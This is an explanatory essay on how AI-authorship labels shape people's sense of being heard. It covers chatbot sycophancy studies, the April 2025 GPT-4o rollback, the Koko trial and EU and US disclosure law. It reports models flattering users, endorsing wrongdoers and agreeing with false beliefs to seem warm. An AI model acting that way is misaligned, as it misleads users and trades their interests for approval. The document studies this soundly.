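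*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a genuine preference tends to stay stable over time, survive equivalent wordings of the question, predict what people choose and fit with their related attitudes. The paper lists emotional support among the subjects on which raters may instead make up a preference on the spot. In its analysis of harmful content, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment on 18.6 percent of prompts.

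Rating a reply as less caring because it is labeled as AI doesn't in itself fail these tests. "90 percent survive" and "10 percent die" give the same information, but "a person wrote this" and "AI wrote this" do not, so a reasonable person can respond to them differently. A better test is whether the drop in ratings depends on how prominent the label is. If the drop came and went with the number of reminders, it would be hard to call it a considered view about machines. In Festor and colleagues' experiments, the penalty for sharing was larger with a label on every page than with occasional reminders, although the gap could partly be chance.

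Whether ratings count as biased also depends on the standard they are compared with. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias in an AI judge as any departure from human preferences. If human raters rated caring replies lower because they came from an AI, and an AI judge did not, the judge would be biased under this definition, whether or not the lower human ratings were desirable. A developer might also want a chatbot to avoid claiming feelings because the claims are false, even if raters rated them highly.

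Giving replies lower ratings because they are labeled as AI seems reasonable when the ratings are used to train a chatbot that comforts people who know it is an AI, provided those people would also value the replies less. It becomes a bias when developers use the same ratings for text that readers will think a person wrote.

### An experiment to test it directly

No published experiment appears to have varied the stated source of both replies while collecting preference data and then compared the resulting reward models. Zhu and colleagues, and Haverals and Martin, varied the labels on pairs of texts, but they labeled one text as human and the other as AI. That design measures b, which normally cancels in training, and provides little evidence about whether the label changes the relative value of understanding and care.

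To test this directly, researchers could ask people to describe something painful from their own lives. One AI model would write each person two replies of similar length, one showing more understanding and the other expressing more shared feeling and care. The researchers would randomly assign participants to be told that AI wrote both replies, that a person wrote both, or nothing about who wrote them. In the first two groups, the label would also appear above each reply. Outside raters would judge the same pairs under the same three conditions, because much of the existing training data comes from such raters.

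If the penalty is uniform, people should choose the more caring reply equally often under both labels. Detecting a shift as large as the one from 57 to 45 percent with 80 percent probability would require about 250 choices per label. Detecting a shift from 57 to 54 percent would require about 4,300. Repeating some pairs a few weeks later would show whether the choices were stable.

The researchers would then train a separate reward model on each group's choices, use each model to tune a copy of the same chatbot, and give the chatbots to new people who knew they were talking to AI. If these users felt more heard by the chatbot trained under the AI label, the raters' discount would reflect something users want. If they felt more heard by the chatbot trained under the human label, the AI label would have made the training worse for users. Another group could ask both chatbots to draft messages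 to friends, who could then rate them.

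## Whether an AI label protects people from flattery and persuasion

Feeling heard includes feeling validated, and telling people they are right is an easy way to make them feel validated. A chatbot trained on ratings of how heard people feel may therefore learn sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. An AI label might offer some protection if people who discount a chatbot's sympathy also discount its agreement, but the few experiments on this suggest that they mostly don't.

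### Recognizing a feeling, endorsing a judgment and flattering

Suppose the woman whose father is in the hospital tells a chatbot that her brother still hasn't called, so she has told the whole family that he doesn't care about their father. She asks whether she was wrong to say that. The reply could contain any of these sentences.

| Sentence in the reply | What it does | What could be wrong with it |
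|---|---|---|
| "You sound frightened for your father and hurt by your brother's silence." | Recognizes a feeling | She may feel something else |
| "You were right to tell them." | Endorses a judgment | Her brother may not know that their father is ill |
| "You're clearly the most loving person in your family." | Flatters | Nobody could know this from one message |

The first sentence leaves her question open, and a friend might then ask whether her brother has heard the news. The second answers it based on only one side of the story. That isn't always sycophantic, because the brother may really have refused to come. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophancy only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) makes a distinction that applies to the third sentence,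 between adopting a user's position and rating the position or the person too highly. A chatbot can do either without the other, for example by praising someone's intelligence while correcting their arithmetic.

Tests of sycophancy don't always distinguish flattery from acknowledging someone's feelings. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, found that eight AI models offered emotional validation in 76 percent of their answers to personal questions, compared with 22 percent for people. One answer they classed as sycophantic told someone worried about unanswered texts that the anxiety was understandable, which only recognizes a feeling. *FIGS* (2026) objects that this test flags any acknowledgment of feelings, even one that opens a correct and independent reply. Cold replies written to avoid the flags passed the test, but most failed the separate *FIGS* measure of well-judged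 validation.

### The usual AI reply validates first

Gueorguieva and colleagues, who found that AI replies to troubled Reddit users tend to open in the same way, also looked for a pattern in the rest of the reply. They found a template in which the writer follows the usual restatement and validation by alternating between advice or information and more reassurance. It fit 83 to 90 percent of the AI replies and 40 percent of the human ones. In the AI replies it fit, it accounted for 85 to 92 percent of the content.

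The researchers had built the template from those same replies, so they tested it again on three newer models' answers to 1,000 Reddit posts. It fit 60 to 83 percent of those answers, but only 6 percent of the top-rated human comments.

In both sets, 89 to 96 percent of each model's replies contained validation. In the first set, no more than 11 percent of any model's replies included a question. One of the paper's examples of validation is "You're not overreacting". This is a judgment about what happened as much as a response to a feeling, and a writer who hasn't asked what happened has little basis for that judgment.

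A reply can follow the template without endorsing everything. When someone's rage at a video game had led to self-harm, one AI reply called their passion for the game understandable but their reaction concerning. The low figure for questions may also partly reflect the task, since questions are less useful in a single reply to a post than in a conversation.

### Agreement from an adviser labeled human or AI

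The most direct test of whether a label protects people from sycophancy comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which *Science* published in March 2026. They first measured how common the behavior is. Across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The models sided with the writer in 51 percent of 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. (The human rate for these posts is zero by construction, because the researchers selected them for that verdict.)

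In one of three later experiments, 801 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from such posts. Each read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. The researchers told some participants that the reply came from another person and others that it came from an AI system, but AI had written every reply. Participants then rated how right they felt they had been, how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, and what they thought of the adviser. The table gives the effects in points on 7-point scales.

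| What people rated | Effect of an affirming reply | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Having been in the right | +1.55 | Not significant |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.04 | Not significant |
| Quality of the reply | +0.90 | −0.64 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.68 | −0.56 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.68 | −1.09 |
| Likelihood of asking the adviser again | +0.96 | −0.67 |

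The AI label lowered every rating of the adviser and the reply. Rated quality fell by about 0.36 standard deviations (calculated from the published interval), close to the AI penalty for empathy in Rubin and colleagues' first study. Yet the affirming reply was about as convincing to people who knew it came from AI as to those who thought it came from a person. Cheng and colleagues conclude that disclosing AI authorship does not weaken the reply's influence.

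That conclusion is a little too firm. Judging by the width of the published intervals, the experiment could reliably detect a protective effect only if the label reduced the influence on feeling right by at least about 0.7 points, or nearly half. It would probably have missed a reduction of a quarter. The participants were also imagining someone else's conflict, and people may respond differently when the conflict is their own.

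The other two experiments help explain the result, though neither varied the source. In one, 804 people read replies in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, so the endorsement itself seems to have influenced them. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight turns. Those who got the affirming model felt 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship.

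None of the experiments included a neutral adviser, because readers often took neutral replies as approval. The differences could therefore come from affirming replies encouraging people, disapproving replies making them reconsider, or both.

The label may not have helped partly because people didn't recognize the agreement as flattery. Participants often called the affirming models "objective" or "fair", and the more objective they found the adviser, the more an affirming reply swayed them. In one example from Stanford University (2026), a user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The AI replied that his actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. Readers who know that an AI wrote this still have to notice that it excuses a long deception.

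### Political messages with an AI label

A persuasive writer tries to change the reader's views rather than confirm them. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four less-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers corrected factual errors in the messages by hand. They told some participants that an "expert AI model" had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

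An unusually high share of participants believed the label they were given, 94.6 percent in the AI-label group and 89.3 percent in the human-label group. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. They moved it 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more). The AI-label and no-label groups differed by 0.11 points.

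At the end of the interval where the AI label reduces persuasion most, it would have removed about 30 percent of the messages' effect, so the study rules out a large protective effect but not a modest one. Among participants who believed their label, the estimate rose to 1.82 points (p = 0.063). This increase is consistent with a small real effect that disbelief diluted, but excluding the disbelievers may also have made the groups less alike. Older participants did respond less to messages labeled as AI than to those labeled as human, by 3.13 points.

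Both labels also claimed expertise. An "expert AI model" may sound more persuasive than plain "AI", and these results, collected in 2024, can't show what a less flattering label would do. Gallegos and colleagues add that factual, well-reasoned messages may persuade people whoever wrote them. Nahar and colleagues' readers rated AI-labeled arguments lower mainly when the reasoning was faulty. A label may therefore protect people more from bad reasoning than from carefully corrected messages like those Gallegos and colleagues used.

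### Less connection, but much the same influence

Together with the earlier experiments, these results suggest that an AI label can make people feel less connected to an adviser without much reducing the adviser's influence on them. The label clearly lowered feelings of connection in Yin and colleagues' experiment, but in other experiments it made little difference to people's opinions on policy or to how right they felt after reading an affirming reply.

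This contrast is plausible, because comfort depends on who offers it, while a reader can assess an argument's reasons without caring who wrote them. Agreement may depend even less on its source. For example, someone who already suspects she was right to denounce her brother needs only a respectable-sounding reason to stop doubting it.

But comparing Yin's recipients with Gallegos's readers doesn't establish the contrast, because the tasks were very different. Yin's participants had described their own troubles, while Gallegos's had read about drug imports. In Gallegos's study, the label changed neither persuasion nor how accurate people judged the message to be, so it doesn't show that a label affects one without the other. Only the experiment on interpersonal conflicts found that the label lowered people's trust in the replies without detectably reducing their influence, but its main ratings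 measured trust and quality, not whether people felt heard.

A study of medical advice by Reis and colleagues is a counterexample, because people were less willing to follow advice that involved AI. Following advice about a colonoscopy requires trusting that the source is competent, which accepting a compliment does not. The contrast may therefore hold best when a chatbot tells people what they want to believe.

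### User ratings and the April 2025 rollback

An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 suggests that knowing a chatbot is AI isn't enough to make people resist its flattery. ChatGPT's users know they are talking to AI, and if that made them resist flattery, their ratings should keep it in check. But according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o on April 25 that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

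The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

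Before the launch, OpenAI had also let a small number of users try the new version, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy at the time and went ahead based on the users' response.

This is the clearest case of people rewarding a system they knew was AI for telling them what they wanted to hear. But the evidence is a company's early assessment of a launch that changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the buttons contributed. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a similar effect across 14 models, where placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Remembering details of someone's life may help a chatbot make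 them feel understood, but it can also make the chatbot more likely to agree with them when it shouldn't.

People prefer agreeable replies less strongly than the rollback might suggest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three public collections of people's choices between AI replies. The preferred reply agreed with the user more than the alternative did more often than it agreed less, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, but ties were the most common result in all three. Much of the preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it. For moral and interpersonal claims that the researchers classed as invalid, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on replies, but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruits raters from five countries.

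Sycophancy begins before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

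*FIGS* criticizes one of the three tests in that study for counting any acknowledgment of feelings, so part of what the models learned from the examples may have been ordinary courtesy. The examples may also reflect older human preferences, because developers often take them from existing models. Even so, the results make it hard to blame sycophancy mainly on the people who rate replies.

### Training a model to be warm

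A developer can also make a model sycophantic without asking anyone for ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style while keeping their meaning. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

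The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the original models, on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. In the paper's example, a user who feels down asks whether the Earth is flat and says they think it is. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

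Further tests suggest that warmth itself caused the additional errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard knowledge and mathematics tests, except for one small model that scored lower on knowledge. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and these made about as many errors as the originals or fewer. But all the questions had checkable answers, and a company with a more elaborate training process might avoid some of the added errors.

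Cheng and colleagues found that a warm style did not make a reply more influential, but they changed the reply's tone while holding its verdict constant. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to sound warmer and found that the answers changed too. So warm wording may not harm readers in itself, but training a model to produce it can make the model more likely to endorse a mistake. One possible reason is that people often soften the truth when they are being kind, and models learn from what people write. A developer who tries to offset the AI penalty by making a model warmer could therefore also make it agree with users more.

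### Whether the AI penalty encourages or restrains agreement

No published experiment appears to have tested how the AI penalty affects sycophancy in training, so any answer is an inference from studies of other questions.

If raters give AI less credit for expressed care, training on their choices would restrain a chatbot's sympathy, but not necessarily its agreement. "You were right to tell them" doesn't claim that the chatbot feels anything, so the belief that AI cannot feel gives raters little reason to discount it. In the earlier invented example, expressed care had a weight of 0.8 under a human label and 0.3 under an AI label. If agreement adds 0.5 under both, raters would prefer the caring reply under the human label and the agreeing reply under the AI label. In that case, the lower credit for care would make the chatbot less sympathetic and more sycophantic.

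The penalty could also encourage companies to make chatbots more agreeable. A company that wants its chatbot to score as well as a human helper, or to reach a fixed level of satisfaction, has to make up for the penalty, and agreeing with users could do that. Ordinary comparisons between two AI replies don't create this incentive, because a uniform penalty lowers both scores equally. In the experiment on interpersonal conflicts, affirming the user raised rated quality by 0.90 points and the AI label lowered it by 0.64. If the two effects add up, people would rate a sycophantic AI about a quarter of a point higher than a disapproving human. They would also be more likely to ask the AI again, though they would still trust its integrity less. A company that wants the highest possible ratings has the same incentive to flatter even without the penalty.

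The penalty probably restrains expressions of sympathy more than it restrains agreement. If it strongly restrained agreement, the thumbs-up data from ChatGPT would be hard to explain. Strong compensation also seems unlikely, because preferences for agreement are modest in most of the collections and models learn much of their sycophancy before preference training begins.

Any restraint could also disappear when developers replace human raters with AI judges. In one test, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using AI judges whose scoring rules either emphasized or suppressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasizing these values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, so a typical set of rules might have a smaller one.

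A small addition to the labeling experiment proposed for preference data could distinguish these possibilities. Participants would describe a real conflict and compare two replies that recognize their feelings equally well, but only one would also tell them they were right. If participants chose that reply less often when told that AI wrote both, the label would be reducing their preference for agreement. If they chose it equally often but gave less credit for expressed care in other pairs, the label would shift training away from sympathy and toward agreement.

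## What the findings imply for telling people they are talking to AI

The AI penalty gives companies a reason to hide the AI, and in January 2023 many people believed a mental health service had done so. Koko is a free service where people in distress get short replies from other users. In October 2022, it let the users writing these replies draft them with GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. They could edit, send or reject each draft. According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, about 4,000 people received help this way, in 30,000 messages, before Koko ended the trial after a few days.

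Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, wrote on Twitter that people had rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those humans wrote alone, and that response times had halved to well under a minute. But "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work", he wrote. Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* reports that he added that simulated empathy feels "weird, empty". Many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived vulnerable people and then told them the truth.

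Morris replied that the "people" in the tweet were the Koko team, who had begun to find the messages formulaic. Users knew about the bot from the sign-up process. According to *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023), recipients also saw the notice "Someone replied to your post! (written in collaboration with Koko Bot)", which did not explain what the bot had done.

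If that account is right, Koko is poor evidence that disclosure destroys comfort, because the high ratings came from people who had seen a label, and Koko reported no drop in ratings after those people learned more. It is also weak evidence that comfort survives disclosure, because the AI-assisted replies arrived faster, which may have raised the ratings, and the notice was easy to misread. Graber-Stiehl (2023) describes how the bot had long offered helpers simple openings such as "I've been there", so regular users may have thought it had contributed nothing more.

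The critics' main objection was about consent. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, no ethics board had reviewed the trial, Morris said it was exempt from informed consent rules, and most people who have used Koko are adolescents. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, told Gizmodo that anyone trying unproven technology on people seeking support should "overly disclose what you're doing". A clearer notice would have met only part of this objection, because someone can know that a bot helped write a message without having agreed to take part in an experiment.

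Koko later let its users choose whether to involve AI, and most opted out, according to National Geographic. Like the participants in Wenger and colleagues' experiments, Koko's users rated AI-written comfort highly but mostly preferred a human when they had the choice.

### What the law requires

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. In July 2026 the EU postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not change this date, as the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Older systems got extra time, until December 2, 2026, only for a separate duty to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content.

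The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the duty, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. A company doesn't have to tell people they are talking to AI if that is already obvious, but the Commission reads this exception narrowly. It may cover a coding tool that only professional developers can use, but not a chatbot open to the general public, whose users may include children and people who know little about AI. Companies can't meet the duty by putting the information only in the terms and conditions or by calling the chatbot an "assistant". Those that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

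New York and California have laws specifically for companion chatbots, which can keep up a personal relationship with a user. The table compares the European duty with the two state laws as their legislatures passed them in 2025.

| | EU, Article 50(1) | New York | California, SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets a notice | Anyone dealing directly with an AI system, unless its nature is obvious | All users of AI companions | Users, if a reasonable person could take the chatbot for a human; always users known to be minors |
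| First notice | By the first interaction and, in the Commission's reading, at the start of each session | At the start, but not more than once a day | No set moment |
| Reminders | No fixed interval | At least every three hours of continued use | At least every three hours of continued use, for users known to be minors |

Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every evening would therefore never see a three-hour reminder in either state. The Commission expects one prominent notice to be enough in most cases, but thinks reminders are "likely to be necessary" in riskier ones. Its examples include children, people in emotional distress and users who may become attached to an AI companion. It also expects a chatbot to identify itself whenever someone asks or seems confused about what it is.

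The Commission says Article 50(1) is meant to help people make informed decisions, avoid relying on AI too much, and adjust their trust. The experiments on flattery and persuasion suggest that notices will affect trust more than reliance, since labeling an adviser as AI lowered people's trust in it without detectably reducing its influence.

The European duty also leaves a gap for emotional support, because it covers only direct contact with an AI system. The Commission requires no notice when a human properly reviews an AI-written reply and sends it as the main person in the conversation. A service like Koko could therefore probably send AI-drafted messages of comfort in Europe without notice under Article 50(1), provided its helpers really review each draft. That is doubtful if many replies go out in well under a minute. Consumer law and research ethics might still require more.

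### The case for hiding the AI

The experiments seem to support hiding that a reply came from AI if all that matters is how comforted people feel. Recipients in Yin, Jia and Wakslak's study felt most heard when Bing had written the reply but they thought a person had. A service that passed off its chatbot as a volunteer might therefore make people feel more heard than a chatbot that was identified as one or a real volunteer would.

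One reply is that people have a right to decide whom they confide in. Wenger and colleagues' participants chose a human more often than not, so a service that hid its AI would often give people the kind of reply they had tried to avoid. People might also have disclosed different things if they had known they were talking to a machine. Better ratings can't make up for this, because people gave them while mistaken about the thing they wanted to choose.

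Concealing AI's involvement may also do harm when people find out. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* simulated this with Japanese participants, who first rated a text's supposed author. They then learned what percentage of the text AI had generated or edited, and rated the author again with those sentences highlighted. The higher the percentage, the more their opinion of the author fell. One participant wrote that a text which had seemed well written now felt "like it lacked a soul".

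However, no group in that study learned about the AI before reading, so it can't show that late disclosure is worse than early. In Jain and colleagues' study, participants' ratings of ChatGPT's replies barely changed when they learned months later that AI had written them. Neither study involved people who had confided in someone. A woman who tells a volunteer about her father and later learns that the volunteer was a program might lose her belief that somebody knew and cared, as well as her good opinion of the message. This is plausible, but the experiments on feeling heard could not test it, since researchers told participants about false labels only after collecting their ratings.

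Concealing AI authorship would also become less effective if it were common. A false human label raises ratings only while people believe human labels, and Rubin and colleagues found that people who suspected AI had helped with a "human" reply gave lower ratings. Replies from real volunteers would then be rated lower too.

The gain from lying is also modest, since recipients in Yin's experiment and Zhao's replication still gave AI-labeled replies high ratings. Neither experiment had a group that got no reply, so the ratings don't measure how much comfort the replies provided. A company could try to make up the difference honestly, for example with better replies or quick access to a person.

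### Whether AI comfort is like a placebo

*Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (Thornton, 2026) compares AI empathy with placebos, which are treatments such as sugar pills that have no active ingredient but can still make patients feel better. An AI reply labeled as human resembles a sugar pill that a doctor passes off as medicine. Doctors have long had to choose between telling patients the truth and keeping a benefit that seems to depend on a false belief, and deciding whether to tell people they are talking to AI involves a similar choice.

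Patients can sometimes benefit from a placebo even when they know it is one. In a 2010 trial, Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues gave pills to people with irritable bowel syndrome and told them the pills were placebos. After three weeks, 59 percent reported adequate relief, compared with 35 percent of those who got no pills. An honestly labeled chatbot might seem similar, helping people even though they know no person is replying.

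The parallel is only partly fair, because Kaptchuk's patients also heard that placebos often help and why, whereas a chatbot's label usually comes with no encouragement. The label experiments may therefore underestimate how much AI support could help when it is offered openly and explained well.

The wording of a reply has an effect of its own, unlike the contents of a sugar pill. Bing's replies scored higher than human ones when both carried the same label. Only the part of the benefit that disappears when people learn that AI wrote the reply is comparable to a deceptive placebo.

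The larger difference is in what people hope to get. A patient whose cramps ease after a placebo is right that they have eased, but someone who feels cared for by a volunteer who doesn't exist is mistaken about being cared for. Openly given placebos are thus a reasonable parallel for benefits that don't require another person to care, such as a calmer mood or a clearer view of a problem, but a poor one for the feeling that somebody cares.

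Neither open nor deceptive placebos support hiding that comfort came from AI. If the comfort works when people know its source, there is no need to lie, and if it works only when they don't know, it depends on a deception they never agreed to.

A placebo can also do harm by keeping a patient from a treatment that works better. Thornton has a similar concern about AI support. In an interview with the Association for Psychological Science, he called for at least as much emphasis on providing high-quality human empathy, and said that people who had it would probably turn to AI less. A truthful label helps a little, because someone who knows that no human has answered yet knows they might still look for one.

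### Repeated reminders

A notice at the start may not be enough if people forget it. A companion chatbot that remembers a user's birthday and writes that it missed them behaves like a person every day, long after the notice has disappeared. An opinion article in Undark (2025) calls for frequent reminders during emotionally sensitive conversations instead of a single disclosure, along with a referral to human support when there are signs of danger. Festor and colleagues found that fewer readers misremembered the label when it appeared on every page, which suggests that repetition keeps people informed. But the AI penalty was also larger in that experiment, so making a label harder to forget may also increase the penalty.

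Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argued in a February 2026 commentary that mandatory reminders may be useless or harmful. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their case. They point to several studies in which people in relationships with chatbots knew their companion was not human and became strongly attached anyway. This is a good reason not to expect reminders to prevent attachment, but it doesn't apply to users who are confused about what they are talking to, such as some young children. Article 50(1) also aims mainly to inform people rather than to prevent attachment.

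They also argue that reminders could strengthen attachment, since people confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge or tease them, and confiding makes people feel closer. The first step has some support, since Raveendhran and Foulk found that people feared judgment less under an AI label. But this did not clearly lead people to disclose more, and Kleinert's students wrote less to a partner they thought was an AI. It is also unclear why a reminder would make people confide more if they already know they are talking to a machine.

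Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are most concerned about people who are already isolated. Laestadius says that reminding such a person that their one source of support isn't human "may backfire by making them feel even more alone". Yin's experiment found no detectable effect of the label on loneliness, but its participants read only one reply and had formed no bond with the AI, so the result offers little reassurance. Campos-Castillo adds that a reminder could encourage a suicidal user to try to join the chatbot in its own reality, a wish that appeared in the last message of a young person who died by suicide. That case shows how dangerous an attachment to a chatbot can become, but it doesn't show that a reminder contributed to the death.

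This puts the two researchers at odds with the Commission, which names emotional distress as a reason to give reminders. They think a reminder is most likely to hurt someone who came to the chatbot out of loneliness, and less likely to do so in a calmer conversation. A European company has some room to satisfy both, because the Commission sets no interval or wording. It could wait until the worst moment has passed and combine the reminder with an offer to connect the user with a person. New York's three-hour rule is less flexible, since a reminder can fall due while a user is describing a wish to die.

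Wording might matter as much as timing. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income, with or without a note that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a 5-point scale. The drop was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, although the researchers had expected it to be larger. Reading a news article is very different from having a conversation about loneliness, but the result suggests that drawing more attention to AI doesn't always make the negative effect of a label stronger, and that an explanation may weaken it.

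No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned users of companion chatbots to different schedules or wordings of reminders. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on this, including on how best to phrase the reminders, according to Michigan State University (2026). A useful trial would compare a notice at the start of each session with reminders at fixed intervals and reminders delayed until a calm moment. It would follow users for weeks and measure both their loneliness and their beliefs about the chatbot.

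For now, the evidence supports a clear notice at the start of a conversation and a truthful answer whenever someone asks or seems confused. These measures correct false beliefs and seldom interrupt people who already know they are talking to AI. The case for reminders at fixed intervals is weaker for adults who sought out a chatbot than for children, who may be less sure what they are talking to.

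### Messages that a person writes with AI help

Disclosure is harder to define when a person sends a message that AI helped write. The AI Act's duties for people who use AI do not apply to purely personal use, so the Act does not require anyone to tell a grieving friend that ChatGPT drafted a condolence note. Whether the sender should is an ethical question that depends partly on what the friend will take the words to mean.

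In the Japanese study, even a little AI help could change what a personal message meant to its reader. One participant, told that AI had contributed 10 percent of an apology letter, wrote that even a little AI use raised doubts about its sincerity. Another, reading a letter to a friend in the hospital that was said to be 30 percent AI, had wanted only "some words of encouragement in their own voice". For other kinds of writing, participants often accepted a small AI contribution. Of the 183 comments that described the AI as an appropriate helper or reported no change in opinion, 68 percent were about texts said to be less than half AI.

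A percentage, however, is a poor description of how AI was used. Someone writing in a second language might draft a letter with care and have AI correct every sentence, which could count as 100 percent AI-edited. A letter in which AI invented a single line about a shared memory would mislead its reader more. For an intimate message, "I used AI to fix my English" is therefore more informative than "AI-assisted", and it attributes the feelings to the sender. The Japanese study also recommends explaining what the AI was used for.

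A sensible rule would be to disclose AI help when the reader would otherwise draw a false conclusion that matters to them. Spelling corrections rarely require disclosure under this rule, but an AI-drafted apology that the sender has barely read does, because the reader will take it as evidence of remorse and reflection. A support service should be more open than a friend, since its users don't know how its volunteers usually write. Koko's notice would have satisfied the rule if it had added that AI might have drafted the whole message.

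People who disclose AI help seem less sincere, while those who keep quiet usually get full credit, so many will keep quiet. Ong told the Association for Psychological Science about a study in which helpers on a mental health platform got AI suggestions for improving their messages. Readers often rated the results as more empathic than messages written by humans alone. If disclosure cancels that improvement, a helper who wants to comfort someone is as tempted to hide the AI as a company is.

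Widespread hidden use of AI could eventually make readers value messages less even when people wrote them alone. Suppose a definite AI label lowers a message's rating by 0.3 standard deviations, and the loss grows in proportion to suspicion. A reader who thinks AI wrote half of all unlabeled messages would rate each of them 0.15 standard deviations lower, including those that people wrote alone. This is mostly a forecast for now, because most people don't suspect AI when they read a personal message. Labels may not spread much suspicion either. In the British experiment, Wang and colleagues found that the note about ChatGPT did not increase people's general concern about misinformation, though one note on one article is a weak test.

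Human writers could respond by saying that they used no AI. When participants in the Japanese study were told that a text was "0%" AI, many praised the author's skill and sincerity, and the researchers compare the effect to the premium people pay for handmade goods. But AI had written all of the texts in the study. A dishonest sender can claim to have written something unaided as easily as an honest one can. Details that only the sender would know are somewhat better evidence, though the sender can give those to a chatbot too. A phone call or a visit is harder to fake, and it also takes the kind of effort that people seem to value in a message.
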